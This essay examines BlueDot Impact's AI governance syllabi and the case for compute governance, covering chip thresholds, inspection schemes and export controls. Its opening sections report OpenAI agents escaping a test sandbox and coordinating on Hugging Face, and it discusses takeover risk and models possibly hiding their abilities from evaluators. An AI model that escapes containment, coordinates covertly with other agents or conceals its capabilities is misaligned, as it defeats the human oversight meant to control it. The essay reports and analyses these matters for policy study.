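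The unit's 22 optional readings include the most forceful texts on each side, such as Karnofsky's "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined" and an essay arguing that the easiest path to transformative AI probably leads to AI takeover. "Racing through a minefield" moved from the core list to the optional list. The readings on present harms are also optional. They include articles on an Israeli targeting system in Gaza and on wrongful arrests, and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known critique of large language models.

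In 2026 no unit makes the basic case for AI risk. Participants start with an event that BlueDot describes in *The Hugging Face Incident and the System Card*. In June and July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped from their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and coordinated with each other on Hugging Face. Participants read METR's investigation and then the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI published two months later. BlueDot asks them what evidence there is for the coordination, what METR left unresolved, and what more a government would need to know.

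An actual escape is better evidence than a thought experiment that AI agents can break out of the limits people set for them. It is weaker evidence that they will cause a catastrophe, because that also requires agents that can overcome the human response and have a reason to try. Someone who doesn't know the arguments that agents could meet these conditions may see the incident only as a serious security failure.

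### Where the basic case went

BlueDot Impact now makes the basic case mainly in *AGI Strategy*, which was for a time a prerequisite for the governance course. But when BlueDot planned its current courses in 2025, it described the two as parallel tracks, one for leaders and entrepreneurs and the other for policymakers.

The risk unit of *AGI Strategy* has changed several times. In March 2026, BlueDot Impact's *Pathways to Harm* gave 55 minutes to five core readings, including "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined", an article on bioterrorism and a paper on how a small group could use AI to seize power. An April outline, under BlueDot Impact's *Racing to a Better Future*, allowed 35 minutes for deciding which threats matter most. It was followed by four options, none with misalignment in its title: power concentration, gradual disempowerment (a slow loss of human influence as society comes to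 rely on AI), pandemics, and the collapse of critical infrastructure.

The outline of BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, written after the Hugging Face incident, is closer to the 2023 governance course. After units on the race to AGI and what drives progress, participants study loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse, and then "bring the arguments together". "Examining the objections" comes in the next unit, after they have compared strategies for responding.

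*AGI Strategy* now argues for most of the premises that the governance course needs, but it may not reach people who doubt them. BlueDot Impact addresses the course page to readers who have read some essays and "don't think the people building AGI have a serious plan". That description hardly fits someone who thinks companies are handling AI well enough, or that AGI is a distraction.

BlueDot Impact suggests that participants in the governance course be familiar with AI's risks. Someone can be familiar with the risks without being convinced of them, so a well-read sceptic could take part. Someone who knows the risks only from newspapers could also take part, but would then have to judge treaties and licensing schemes without having worked through the arguments for them.

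### Two later additions

The courses give much more space to the concentration of power and the intelligence explosion in 2026 than they did in 2023, though neither idea is new. Dafoe named entrenched totalitarian rule as a danger in 2018, and people who took the field-building track in 2023 read a review of arguments that AI might cause explosive economic growth. But BlueDot's three examples of catastrophe in 2023 did not include a small group using AI to take control.

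Considering the risk of concentrated power changes which policies look attractive. Before rebuilding its courses, BlueDot Impact interviewed more than 50 experts on AI safety. Their preferred strategies ranged from central government control over the training and release of AI, favoured by those most worried about bad actors, to decentralised development and a more resilient society, favoured by those most worried about concentrated power. The same policy can reduce one risk and increase another. For example, a government that monitors every large data centre may stop a terrorist group, but it may also become very hard to remove.

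BlueDot puts this problem to participants in *Grappling with the Intelligence Explosion*, the main part of the fourth unit in 2026. By then they have read about acceleration and deterrence, and BlueDot warns that they may naturally want to centralise. It assigns an essay by Richard Ngo, who designed the first alignment course, on why centralised agents are more efficient and distributed ones more robust. The notes to the essay add that strong central oversight is also how a society ends up with "lock-in, capture, and abuse".

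The main argument about speed comes from a core reading in the same unit, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. They begin with human research effort, which grows by about 4% a year. For AI, they estimate that the computing power available to run models grows 2.5-fold each year, while the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold. Multiplying the two gives:

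2.5 × 10 = 25

The number of AI researchers that companies could run would grow about 25-fold each year. If AI's total research effort equalled that of all human researchers, then a year later human effort would have grown by 4% and AI effort 25-fold, making the combined total about 13 times as large. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a hundred years of technological progress could probably happen in less than ten.

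Most of the conclusion rests on two assumptions. The trends must continue until AI matches human researchers, and extra thinking must turn into discoveries at roughly the usual rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be slower wherever it needs expensive or lengthy experiments, as in drug development. They also expect human decisions to lag behind, which causes much of their worry. They calculate that if the twentieth century had run ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

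Like Dafoe, they reject the view that everything depends on alignment. Besides a takeover by people with obedient AI, they worry about new weapons and about questions, such as the rights of digital beings, that governments might have to settle very quickly. This argument is useful for a course on institutions because it gives lawyers and diplomats work to do whatever happens in alignment research.

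BlueDot Impact treats an intelligence explosion as uncertain. Participants also read a report with competing models of automated research and OpenAI's account of its own work, and they are told that more code and more experiments don't necessarily bring proportionately faster progress. BlueDot covers timing more fully here than the 2023 course did. The exercise that follows, *Governance Under Acceleration*, asks participants to assume that an intelligence explosion has begun, find where their favourite policy first fails, and redesign it. They must also say what they would change if progress turned out slower.

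The exercise is a reasonable stress test, because a good policy has to work in a crisis as well as in calm conditions. But the unit has no matching exercise in which AI spreads slowly through hospitals and ministries over thirty years and someone has to decide which emergency powers to repeal.

### The critics on the syllabus

The physicist Michael Nielsen, the most prominent dissenter in the 2026 core readings, is in some ways more worried than the people Nielsen criticises. In the essay that BlueDot Impact assigns, Nielsen argues that the fundamental danger is the power that comes from a deep understanding of reality, and that rogue AI is secondary. Even if an AI system does exactly what its user wants, it will find a cheap way to kill millions of people if the user wants one and such a method exists. Nielsen calls these methods "recipes for ruin". Regulators can control how a company releases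 a model, but they cannot recall knowledge that has already spread.

BlueDot introduces Nielsen's essay by observing that most of the other readings assume the task is to control who does what with AI, and asks what his argument would mean for every proposal since the third unit. Much of the argument depends on whether there are recipes for catastrophe that are cheap, easy to follow and hard to defend against, and nobody knows whether there are. Even if such recipes exist, control could still be useful, because restricting access to a model could give people time to prepare defences. Nielsen favours building protective technology faster than dangerous technology, but admits he sees no complete way to make this work.

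The best-known sceptics of the superintelligence story are in the optional readings. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but were still "normal" in their sense. They oppose both utopian and dystopian views for treating AI as something like a separate species. They later explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

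BlueDot recommends only the policy part of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. It tells participants that they end up close to one of the core proposals "from a very different forecast", and asks where the essay and the proposal disagree. The question is good but hard to answer from the policy part alone, because the disagreement is about the forecast. Participants who read only the core list will not encounter this disagreement.

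Their position has also changed with the technology. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They chart opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capable model and an effect on the world. AI company chiefs who expect a century of progress in a few years score high on potential and low on obstacles. According to Kapoor and colleagues, so do some of the industry's fiercest critics, because they too assume that capability alone decides what happens. People who want to protect existing professions and institutions from disruption score low on potential and high on obstacles. The three want more work that takes both the potential and the obstacles seriously.

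Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their example. A believer in superintelligence may predict that it will soon cure nearly all diseases, and an opponent may answer that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are an obstacle, but they think the useful question is how to make them faster without making them less safe.

The essay raises three points for a course like BlueDot's to discuss. It distinguishes when a capability arrives from when it has effects. It predicts that highly capable models will remain widely available, in which case rules for a few companies cannot be enough. It also treats alignment as one defence among many and calls resilience the most neglected. Its evidence on automated research is that expert reviewers firmly rejected papers written by frontier AI agents. That result applies to particular models in a year of rapid change, and the plan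 is to repeat the test regularly.

Kapoor and colleagues' argument that obstacles slow the adoption of AI applies better to beneficial uses than to attacks. A hospital has to satisfy regulators, retrain staff and rewrite contracts before a new model changes anything, whereas a criminal doesn't need anyone's approval. They can reply that this is why resilience matters, but they would then be accepting much of the case for worrying about misuse.

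BlueDot assigns some critics as core reading in 2026. In *When, if ever, should frontier development be slowed*, participants must test their preferred way of slowing AI against the arguments of Nora Belrose, who argues that a pause would backfire, and Nick Bostrom, who considers what people alive today would lose from a delay. Both challenge slowing AI as a remedy, and someone could agree with them and still think AI very dangerous.

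In its question on open-weight models, the course comes closer to challenging the premise that a few developers control the frontier. BlueDot Impact tells participants that good open models are already plentiful and that people can train fairly large ones across consumer hardware. According to one reading, open models are consistently six to nine months behind the best closed ones. A policy that depends on a handful of companies may therefore work only for the newest capabilities, and only for a short time.

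### Learning to compare premises

The 2026 course makes assumptions most visible in its third unit. In BlueDot Impact's *Visions of Victory*, participants start with "Radical Optionality", which BlueDot describes as a strategy for acting when you don't know which world you are in. The strategy is attractive because people with different forecasts can support it. A civil servant who expects superintelligence in three years and a colleague who does not might both want the government to have enough technical staff to tell who is right.

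They then use a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that maps nine "strategic visions" on two scales, from private to government control and from centralised to distributed. The report also rates each vision on takeover risk, war risk, concentration of power, and feasibility. Participants can see, for instance, that two people who both want AI to be safe may disagree because one fears war and the other fears a dictator. BlueDot also directs them to a section on which policies are worth pursuing under any of the visions. None of the four ratings mentions misuse or present harms in its name, so a reader mainly worried about either has to rate the visions on it separately.

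The third core reading, *AI Governance at the Frontier*, examines the assumptions behind individual proposals. In this report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Mina Narayanan, Jessica Ji and colleagues (2025) define an assumption as a condition that must be true for a proposal to work. To find these conditions, they break a proposal into four parts (why to govern, what to govern, who governs, and how) and check how the parts fit together. For example, a bill that gives a state agency the job of setting technical standards assumes that the agency has people who can do this.

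They apply the method to five American proposals, from OpenAI, a group of civil society organisations, researchers, California legislators and four US senators. Most assume that frontier AI could cause severe catastrophes. Four assume that government has enough technical talent, and four that independent auditors exist and can get the access they need. There is no consensus on which techniques reduce risk. The practical advice is to invest in things many proposals need, such as training auditors, because this keeps several options open.

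This method is easy to learn, and readers can use it on proposals they like as well as ones they dislike. It cannot show whether an assumption is true, and five proposals could all share the same mistake. Their agreement on catastrophic risk is also less significant than it looks, because Mina Narayanan and colleagues chose proposals that were generally aimed at frontier AI. The exception was the civil society plan, which focuses on consumer safety and competition between companies.

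People may also be unable to change their premises one at a time. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, and hard to understand one worldview while committed to another. If they are right, a participant who fills in the IAPS table may be comparing other people's conclusions while still assuming their own forecast. BlueDot's exercise *Face off* partly addresses this problem. Participants choose between a worldwide moratorium and continued development under international verification, and anyone who rejects both must name a premise the two plans share and say what follows from rejecting it.

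### Four policies without misalignment

The same method can show how much depends on the misalignment premise. Suppose the other premises stay the same, but AI systems reliably try to do what their developers and users intend, and some people would use them to make biological weapons or attack power grids. Licensing, evaluations, incident reporting and a moratorium then fare quite differently.

Nearly all of the case for licensing holds without assuming that an AI has aims of its own. Under the senators' proposal, as Mina Narayanan and colleagues describe it, developers would notify a federal body before training a frontier model, protect the model from theft, and receive a licence whose level depended on tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. The conditions of a licence might change, however. If the worry is misuse by strangers, a model that only a few trusted employees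 can use is much less dangerous, so the regulator could concentrate on public release and security, and worry less about a company's internal use.

Some evaluations would still make sense, such as testing whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen or break into a computer network on its own. Testing for power-seeking behaviour, which was part of OpenAI's approach in 2023, would serve little purpose. The remaining tests would be easier to trust because nobody would have to wonder whether the model was hiding its abilities.

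Governments would still need incident reports, but about different incidents. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to report events such as the accidental release of a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it. Such a leak matters a great deal if the danger is misuse, as do the bill's categories of mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. Its category for serious crimes by a model acting without human oversight would shrink to cases of negligence, and an escape like the one at Hugging Face would be a lesson about computer security, not a wider warning about the goals AI systems might have.

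The case for a moratorium weakens the most if loss of control is not a risk. In an optional reading on "theories of victory", Convergence Analysis points out that if a country is likely to lose control of a superintelligent system, building one may be against its own interests, whatever advantage the system might bring. Without that risk, every government has a strong reason to build one and to suspect the others of doing so. AI also has peaceful uses that nuclear weapons lack, so a ban would give up better medicine and higher productivity, while limits on access might stop most misuse and sacrifice fewer of these benefits.

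Still, one can argue for a moratorium without believing in misalignment. Einstein and Niels Bohr wanted international control of nuclear weapons because of what people might do with them, even though, as the same authors note, the weapons posed no risk of acting on their own. Someone who shares Nielsen's fear that dangerous knowledge cannot be contained could support a moratorium for a similar reason. But that person also has to assume that safeguards on access will fail, and to explain why a ban would succeed when the attempts at international control in the 1940s did not.

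Participants in 2026 have to choose among such policies, and the misalignment premise matters much more for some policies than for others. Someone who goes straight into the governance course can probably judge incident reporting well enough. To judge a moratorium, they also need a view on how likely AI is to escape human control, and BlueDot teaches the arguments for that risk mainly outside that course.

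### Whether an introduction has to start somewhere

BlueDot Impact acknowledged the debate about its subject and offered the readings only as "a useful entry point" for people who want to reduce extreme risks. No introduction can argue for every premise it relies on. A course on climate policy, for example, can reasonably leave the physics to another department.

The comparison with climate policy is limited because climate scientists broadly agree that greenhouse gases warm the planet, while AI experts still disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is and how it would happen. If a course leaves out a disputed premise that a policy depends on, students lack something they need to judge the policy.

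The case for leaving these arguments out was strongest when *AGI Strategy* was a prerequisite, because repeating them would have wasted time. Now that it is not, newcomers can arrive without having considered them. BlueDot selects applicants and expects them to read critically, and a good facilitator may raise the missing objections, but none of this guarantees that a group will discuss, for example, whether AI is likely to develop goals its makers did not intend.

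Lack of time only partly explains why a course would leave out its premises or the case against them. The 2024–25 organisers fitted a core reading by a sceptic into a unit of 2 hours 20 minutes, and the 2023 organisers stated several of their premises in a couple of sentences. In 2026 BlueDot assigns 3 hours 40 minutes of reading on the intelligence explosion alone. It could move the forecasting part of *AI as Normal Technology* into that unit in place of one other reading, so that participants would meet the disagreement before designing a policy around the explosion. One person who took the alignment course wrote afterwards that they wished it had more counter-arguments to the classic case for AI risk.

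The defence works best for the premise that catastrophic risks deserve priority over present harms, because people can disagree about priorities indefinitely and a course needs a subject. BlueDot is open about its choice, which settles what the course covers. But a participant who later joins a ministry will have to divide money and staff between both kinds of harm, and in 2021 the organisers of a small reading group thought the question of which to prioritise was worth a unit.

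## Compute governance

Compute governance means using control or knowledge of AI chips and computing power to shape AI development. Anyone can read a paper on how to train a language model, but training one of the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The need for so many chips gives a physical basis to the premise that a few developers control the frontier.

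Chips were a central topic in BlueDot's 2023 governance course. According to *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, participants began with Ben Buchanan's "AI triad" of data, algorithms and compute. The week on non-proliferation included BlueDot's primer on AI chips and Lennart Heim's introduction to compute governance. The next week included Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), on how inspectors could use chips to check whether developers follow agreed rules. Shavit's work was also a main reading in BlueDot Impact's *Governance (Alignment 23)*, the optional governance week of that year's alignment course.

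### Why chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the fullest statement of the case for compute governance, appeared after the 2023 syllabus. It rates the inputs AI developers need by how easily a government could control them. Markus Anderljung and Richard Ngo, two of its 19 authors, had helped to shape the courses.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent |
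|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Concentrated supply chain | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

The ratings are Sastry and colleagues' own judgement, but the reasons are fairly concrete. A large AI data centre can cover several football fields and needs planning permission and a great deal of electricity. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres in 2023 were as large as the type used to train GPT-4.

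Chips are excludable because whoever holds one can disconnect other users, and because two people cannot use the same computing power at once. Neither is true of a published algorithm. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Officials can also count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Compute is easier to govern because few companies are in its supply chain. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML makes. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data centre graphics chips.

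*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) gives some idea of how much outsiders can learn about a data centre's computing power. Cottier and Bye bought satellite images of the Huawei site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, and counted the cooling units on the roofs. From the type and size of the units, they estimated how much heat the buildings could shed, and so how much power the computers inside could draw. Blurred colours around the fans suggested they were turning. Using data on chip sales as well, Cottier and Bye estimated the operational computing power at 81,000 H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip often used as a yardstick.

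The 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, so the top is about four times the bottom. That is precise enough to compare countries but probably not to enforce a limit. The images also don't show what the chips were computing.

A dangerous model is easiest to detect during training. Sastry and colleagues expect governments to regulate how people use finished models, as they do with most products, but think such rules would miss the worst risks, because a single copy of a model runs on fairly little hardware and thieves can copy a model without anyone noticing.

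### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues group the possible policies under three capacities that a government might want.

Visibility means knowing who is developing and using advanced AI. Most developers rent their chips from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so ownership records are not enough. Governments could require cloud companies to identify their customers, as banks do, and to report very large computing jobs. An international registry could record each sale of an AI chip. Data centre operators could also share limited information about what their machines are doing, such as their internet traffic. A cluster that serves users has constant traffic, whereas a training cluster mostly reads data stored on site.

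Better information might also reduce the pressure to race. During the Cold War, overestimates of Soviet missile numbers put pressure on the United States to build more missiles. A country that sees a rival's huge data centre without knowing its purpose could react similarly.

Allocation means influencing who gets computing power. A government could subsidise chips for public health research or for defences against cyberattacks, and rich countries could reserve some capacity for poorer ones. Governments could also try to change the overall pace of AI. A yearly quota on chip production would be a crude way to do this, raising prices and hurting buyers who already struggle to pay. Sastry and colleagues also consider a compute reserve that would buy most of the best chips at market prices and then release them gradually, a little like a strategic oil reserve.

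Enforcement means responding when someone breaks a rule, and the ideas for it are the most speculative. Manufacturers could limit how many chips can connect to each other, which would prevent very large training runs, or build chips that can be disabled remotely. Under multiparty control, a risky training run could not start unless several parties agreed.

The authors disagree about which of these policies would be desirable. Some were already in pilot projects in 2024, while others still needed basic research.

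### Counting training compute

A rule based on compute needs a number. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic. For a standard language model, a simple approximation gives the total used in training:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) it trains on. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

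Chinchilla, the model in Shavit's title, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the 5.76 × 10²³ that Shavit lists. Two larger cases show how the formula works with legal thresholds:

- 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens: 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

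The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, and several US measures have used 10²⁶. The smaller model is below both, though training it on 24 trillion tokens would put it above the EU threshold. The larger model used almost four times the EU threshold but 38% of the US one.

The main attraction of a compute threshold is that developers can tell whether a rule will apply long before anyone can test what the model can do, because they choose the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) before training starts.

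Few of the American rules that used 10²⁶ are still in force.

| Threshold | Measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act: extra duties for general-purpose models presumed to pose systemic risk | Has applied to new models since August 2025 |
| 10²⁶ | US Executive Order 14110: developers report large training runs and safety tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
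| 10²⁶ | US AI Diffusion Rule: export controls on the weights of closed models | Never enforced; formally rescinded in November 2026 |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53, a state law on frontier developers | In force since January 2026 |

American developers no longer have to report training runs to the federal government, so a participant who learned in 2024 that they must would now be wrong. The European threshold remains, but it now covers more than a handful of companies. The chips at Horinger could perform 10²⁵ operations in about a day and a half and 10²⁶ in about two weeks at full theoretical speed. At a more realistic 40% of that speed, 10²⁶ operations would take about five weeks.

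### Shavit's inspection scheme

A threshold helps only if someone can tell when a developer has crossed it. Shavit's paper tries to solve this for two parties who don't trust each other, such as a regulator and a company, or the United States and China. The scheme has five steps:

1. Governments keep a directory of AI chips. They monitor the factories that can make advanced chips, of which there were fewer than two dozen in 2023, and track each chip by its serial number until it reaches its owner.
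2. Each chip keeps an occasional record. At random moments its firmware, the low-level software that runs it, pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The owner stores the copy, while the chip saves a hash, a short code that works as the copy's fingerprint.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the settings, the training data in order, and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors receive only hashes of the transcript at this stage.
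4. Inspectors pick chips at random. They visit the data centre or have the chips brought to a neutral site, where they check the serial numbers, look for tampering and read the saved hashes.
5. The developer must produce a transcript that accounts for each hash. On a computer cluster that both sides trust, cut off from the outside world, they rerun short segments of the training and check that the results match. Programs on the same cluster then test whether the run broke a rule, for instance by using too much compute.

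The timing in the second step is random because a developer who knew when the next copy was due could load a harmless model just beforehand. The trusted cluster lets the developer prove what it did without showing inspectors its data or its model.

Shavit also works out how many chips inspectors would need to check. Suppose a forbidden run uses a share q of the world's AI chips for a month, and each chip makes a record every ten days on average. About 95% of the chips in the run will then hold at least one. If inspectors check s chips at random, the chance that they miss the run entirely is about:

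(1 − 0.95q)ˢ

Shavit wants the chance that inspectors miss a large training run to be no more than 10%. Shavit's example assumes ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. A run of roughly 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy about 1,270 of them for a month, so inspectors would have to check about 19,000 chips a month, or 232,000 a year. If each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

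This is a surprisingly small staff for monitoring the whole world, but the number of people needed depends heavily on the size of the training run inspectors are trying to catch. To catch a run a tenth as large, they would need to check about ten times as many chips, which would take roughly 2,300 people.

Staffing may also be easier than solving the technical problems. When Shavit wrote, nobody had a secure way to prove that a training transcript was genuine, and researchers had already fooled earlier versions of the method. Chips cannot easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some would have to be exempt. Hundreds of thousands of chips already sold lacked some of the necessary security features. Shavit presents the scheme as a list of problems to solve and does not claim it is ready to use.

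Several proposed treaties would rely on chip monitoring. Even perfect monitoring would not cover small models or control what people do with a model after training.

### Export controls

The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and has done so since October 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, describes these restrictions and revises the original rule. In Sastry and colleagues' terms, this is allocation, because the government decides who cannot have chips.

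Export controls fit the topic of BlueDot's 2023 week on non-proliferation, and other courses teach them directly. MIT's *AI Governance & Liability*, one week of a fellowship, assigns an article on how the controls "have (and haven't) curbed Chinese AI". By the end of the week, fellows should be able to assess the controls' effect and explain compute governance in terms of visibility, allocation and enforcement.

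The controls are difficult to teach because they change often. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the weights of closed models (Hogan Lovells, 2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then loosened the policy on China. The bureau would consider licence applications for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming refusal. It also limited total shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half of what its maker shipped to American users.

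The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) tightened policy again when it took effect on 19 November. Until then, a Chinese company that could not buy an Nvidia chip could often rent one in another country. Exporters now need a licence to supply an overseas data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. Computing for recommendation systems in online shops and social networks is exempt.

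Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the bureau thinks buyers there are more likely than most to pass the chips on. American companies operating in those five countries are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the rule makes it harder for chip factories to show that a customer's design falls outside the controls.

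### What the controls have done

There is strong evidence that China has less computing power than the United States. Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but according to Cottier and Bye it has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei's main chip has about three quarters of the performance of an H100, while Nvidia's newer chips have two and a half times the performance of an H100. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei produces roughly 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia.

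Export controls plausibly explain much of Huawei's difficulty in catching up with Nvidia, since AI chips need fast memory and advanced manufacturing equipment that China struggles to replace. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. However, nobody can observe what Huawei would have achieved without the controls, and Nvidia was already far ahead when the controls began.

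Chinese companies have Nvidia chips as well as Huawei's. In *No Red Flags* by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. That is over five times the capacity of the AI buildings at Horinger.

The public evidence of smuggling comes from trade statistics. Taiwan records where it sends goods, and China records where goods were made, so when a server travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia, Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia and China counts it as an import from Taiwan. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. Some of these servers are ordinary ones that anyone may sell to China, but Nanos and colleagues calculate an average price of $350,000 to $450,000 for units arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia, far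 too high for ordinary servers. SemiAnalysis sells data on this trade and has an interest in finding a large hidden market, so the total is less certain than the existence of smuggling.

The effect on Chinese models is much harder to see. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (May 2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American models that year, while the United States kept a large lead in total computing power. By December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

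Such short delays would be surprising if building a capable model depended only on chips. In the newsletter essay *AI*, Parekh (2026) says Chinese companies kept up by using smuggled chips, renting chips just outside China, and training their own models on the outputs of American ones. American officials and companies moved against all three practices in November 2026. If controls on access matter as much as their supporters believe, the gap should widen during 2027.

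Controls may also matter more for how widely a country can use AI than for how good its best model is, an argument RAND makes about total computing power. On the same reasoning, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns against selling the H200 to China. It calculates that exporting three million of them in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

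### Ways around the threshold

The oldest objection to compute governance is that algorithms improve. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need only 10²⁵ in about two years at the lower rate, or in about seven months at the higher rate.

Regulators could lower the threshold to keep up, but they would then have to monitor more and more developers. Monitoring might eventually stop being useful, for example if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single gaming chip. The same trend would overwhelm Shavit's inspectors, who must check more chips as the training run they are looking for gets smaller.

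One reply, which Shavit suggests, is that the most worrying models may be those with new abilities at the frontier, where developers will keep using as much compute as they can get. Another is that restricting chips may also slow algorithmic progress, because, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out, researchers need computing power to test new ideas. Both replies apply to the first developer to reach a dangerous capability, but not to those that reach it much later.

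Another problem is that a developer can also use compute after training, when the model is running (inference). A model may do better if it reasons for longer, or produces many answers and picks the best. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that does more work for each answer. None of the threshold rules the paper reviews places any obligation on inference compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a combined measure, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute, but calls it imperfect.

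Developers can also build on models that others have trained. In distillation, a small model is trained on the outputs of a larger one and keeps much of the larger model's ability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. It also quotes Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

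These last two problems weaken the case for training thresholds much more than the case for controlling chips. Heavy inference still runs on chips, often in the same large data centres, and a country with few chips can serve fewer users and run fewer AI agents. Someone could therefore accept Hooker's criticism of the 10²⁵ line and still support export controls. Distillation is harder for supporters of either policy to answer, because the person doing it benefits from computing power that someone else has already used.

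Distributed training could undermine the inspections, because if developers can split a run across many small sites, no single building will stand out in a satellite image. This is becoming easier, since reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, needs less communication between machines than earlier training methods. Shavit proposes treating all the world's chip owners as one and sampling chips from the whole stock. This works only for chips in the directory, so it would miss smuggled chips. It also deliberately leaves out gaming chips, because monitoring them would mean policing people's home computers.

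### Who does the monitoring

A system that can find every large training run also gives great power to whoever runs it, a risk that Sastry and colleagues take seriously. A regulator that collected reports from every developer would know more about frontier AI than any company, which would make its files a target for spies. Staff who left to join a developer could take knowledge of its competitors with them. An official in charge of a compute reserve could deny chips to a company or country for political reasons.

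Their guardrails include exempting small-scale computing, using technology that protects privacy, and periodically reviewing which chips need control. These would help protect individuals and small laboratories but do less for countries that do not make chips. The November 2026 rule shows how one government can use its position in the supply chain. The bureau says it may impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, or lower their status in the export control system. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the bureau introduced the licences for Brazil and the four Asian countries without the usual advance notice and comment.

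Sastry and colleagues had anticipated some of this conflict. If exporters prefer buyers in countries with strong institutions because chips are less likely to be smuggled from there, poorer countries will tend to lose access. A policy to stop smuggling can therefore work against another of the paper's aims, spreading computing power more evenly.

### From core reading to background

The 2024–25 course presented compute governance as one proposal alongside others, such as international institutions and conditional safety commitments. It no longer treated chips as part of a non-proliferation strategy. BlueDot Impact's *Proposals to Govern AI* lists "Computing Power and the Governance of AI" among eight main readings for one unit, with 2 hours 10 minutes allotted for all eight.

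By 2026, BlueDot Impact had made the paper by Sastry and colleagues optional. BlueDot lists it as "foundational" in *Plan S vs Plan A*, an exercise in which participants choose between a moratorium and verified progress. The core readings include the summary of a plan for verifying an international agreement.

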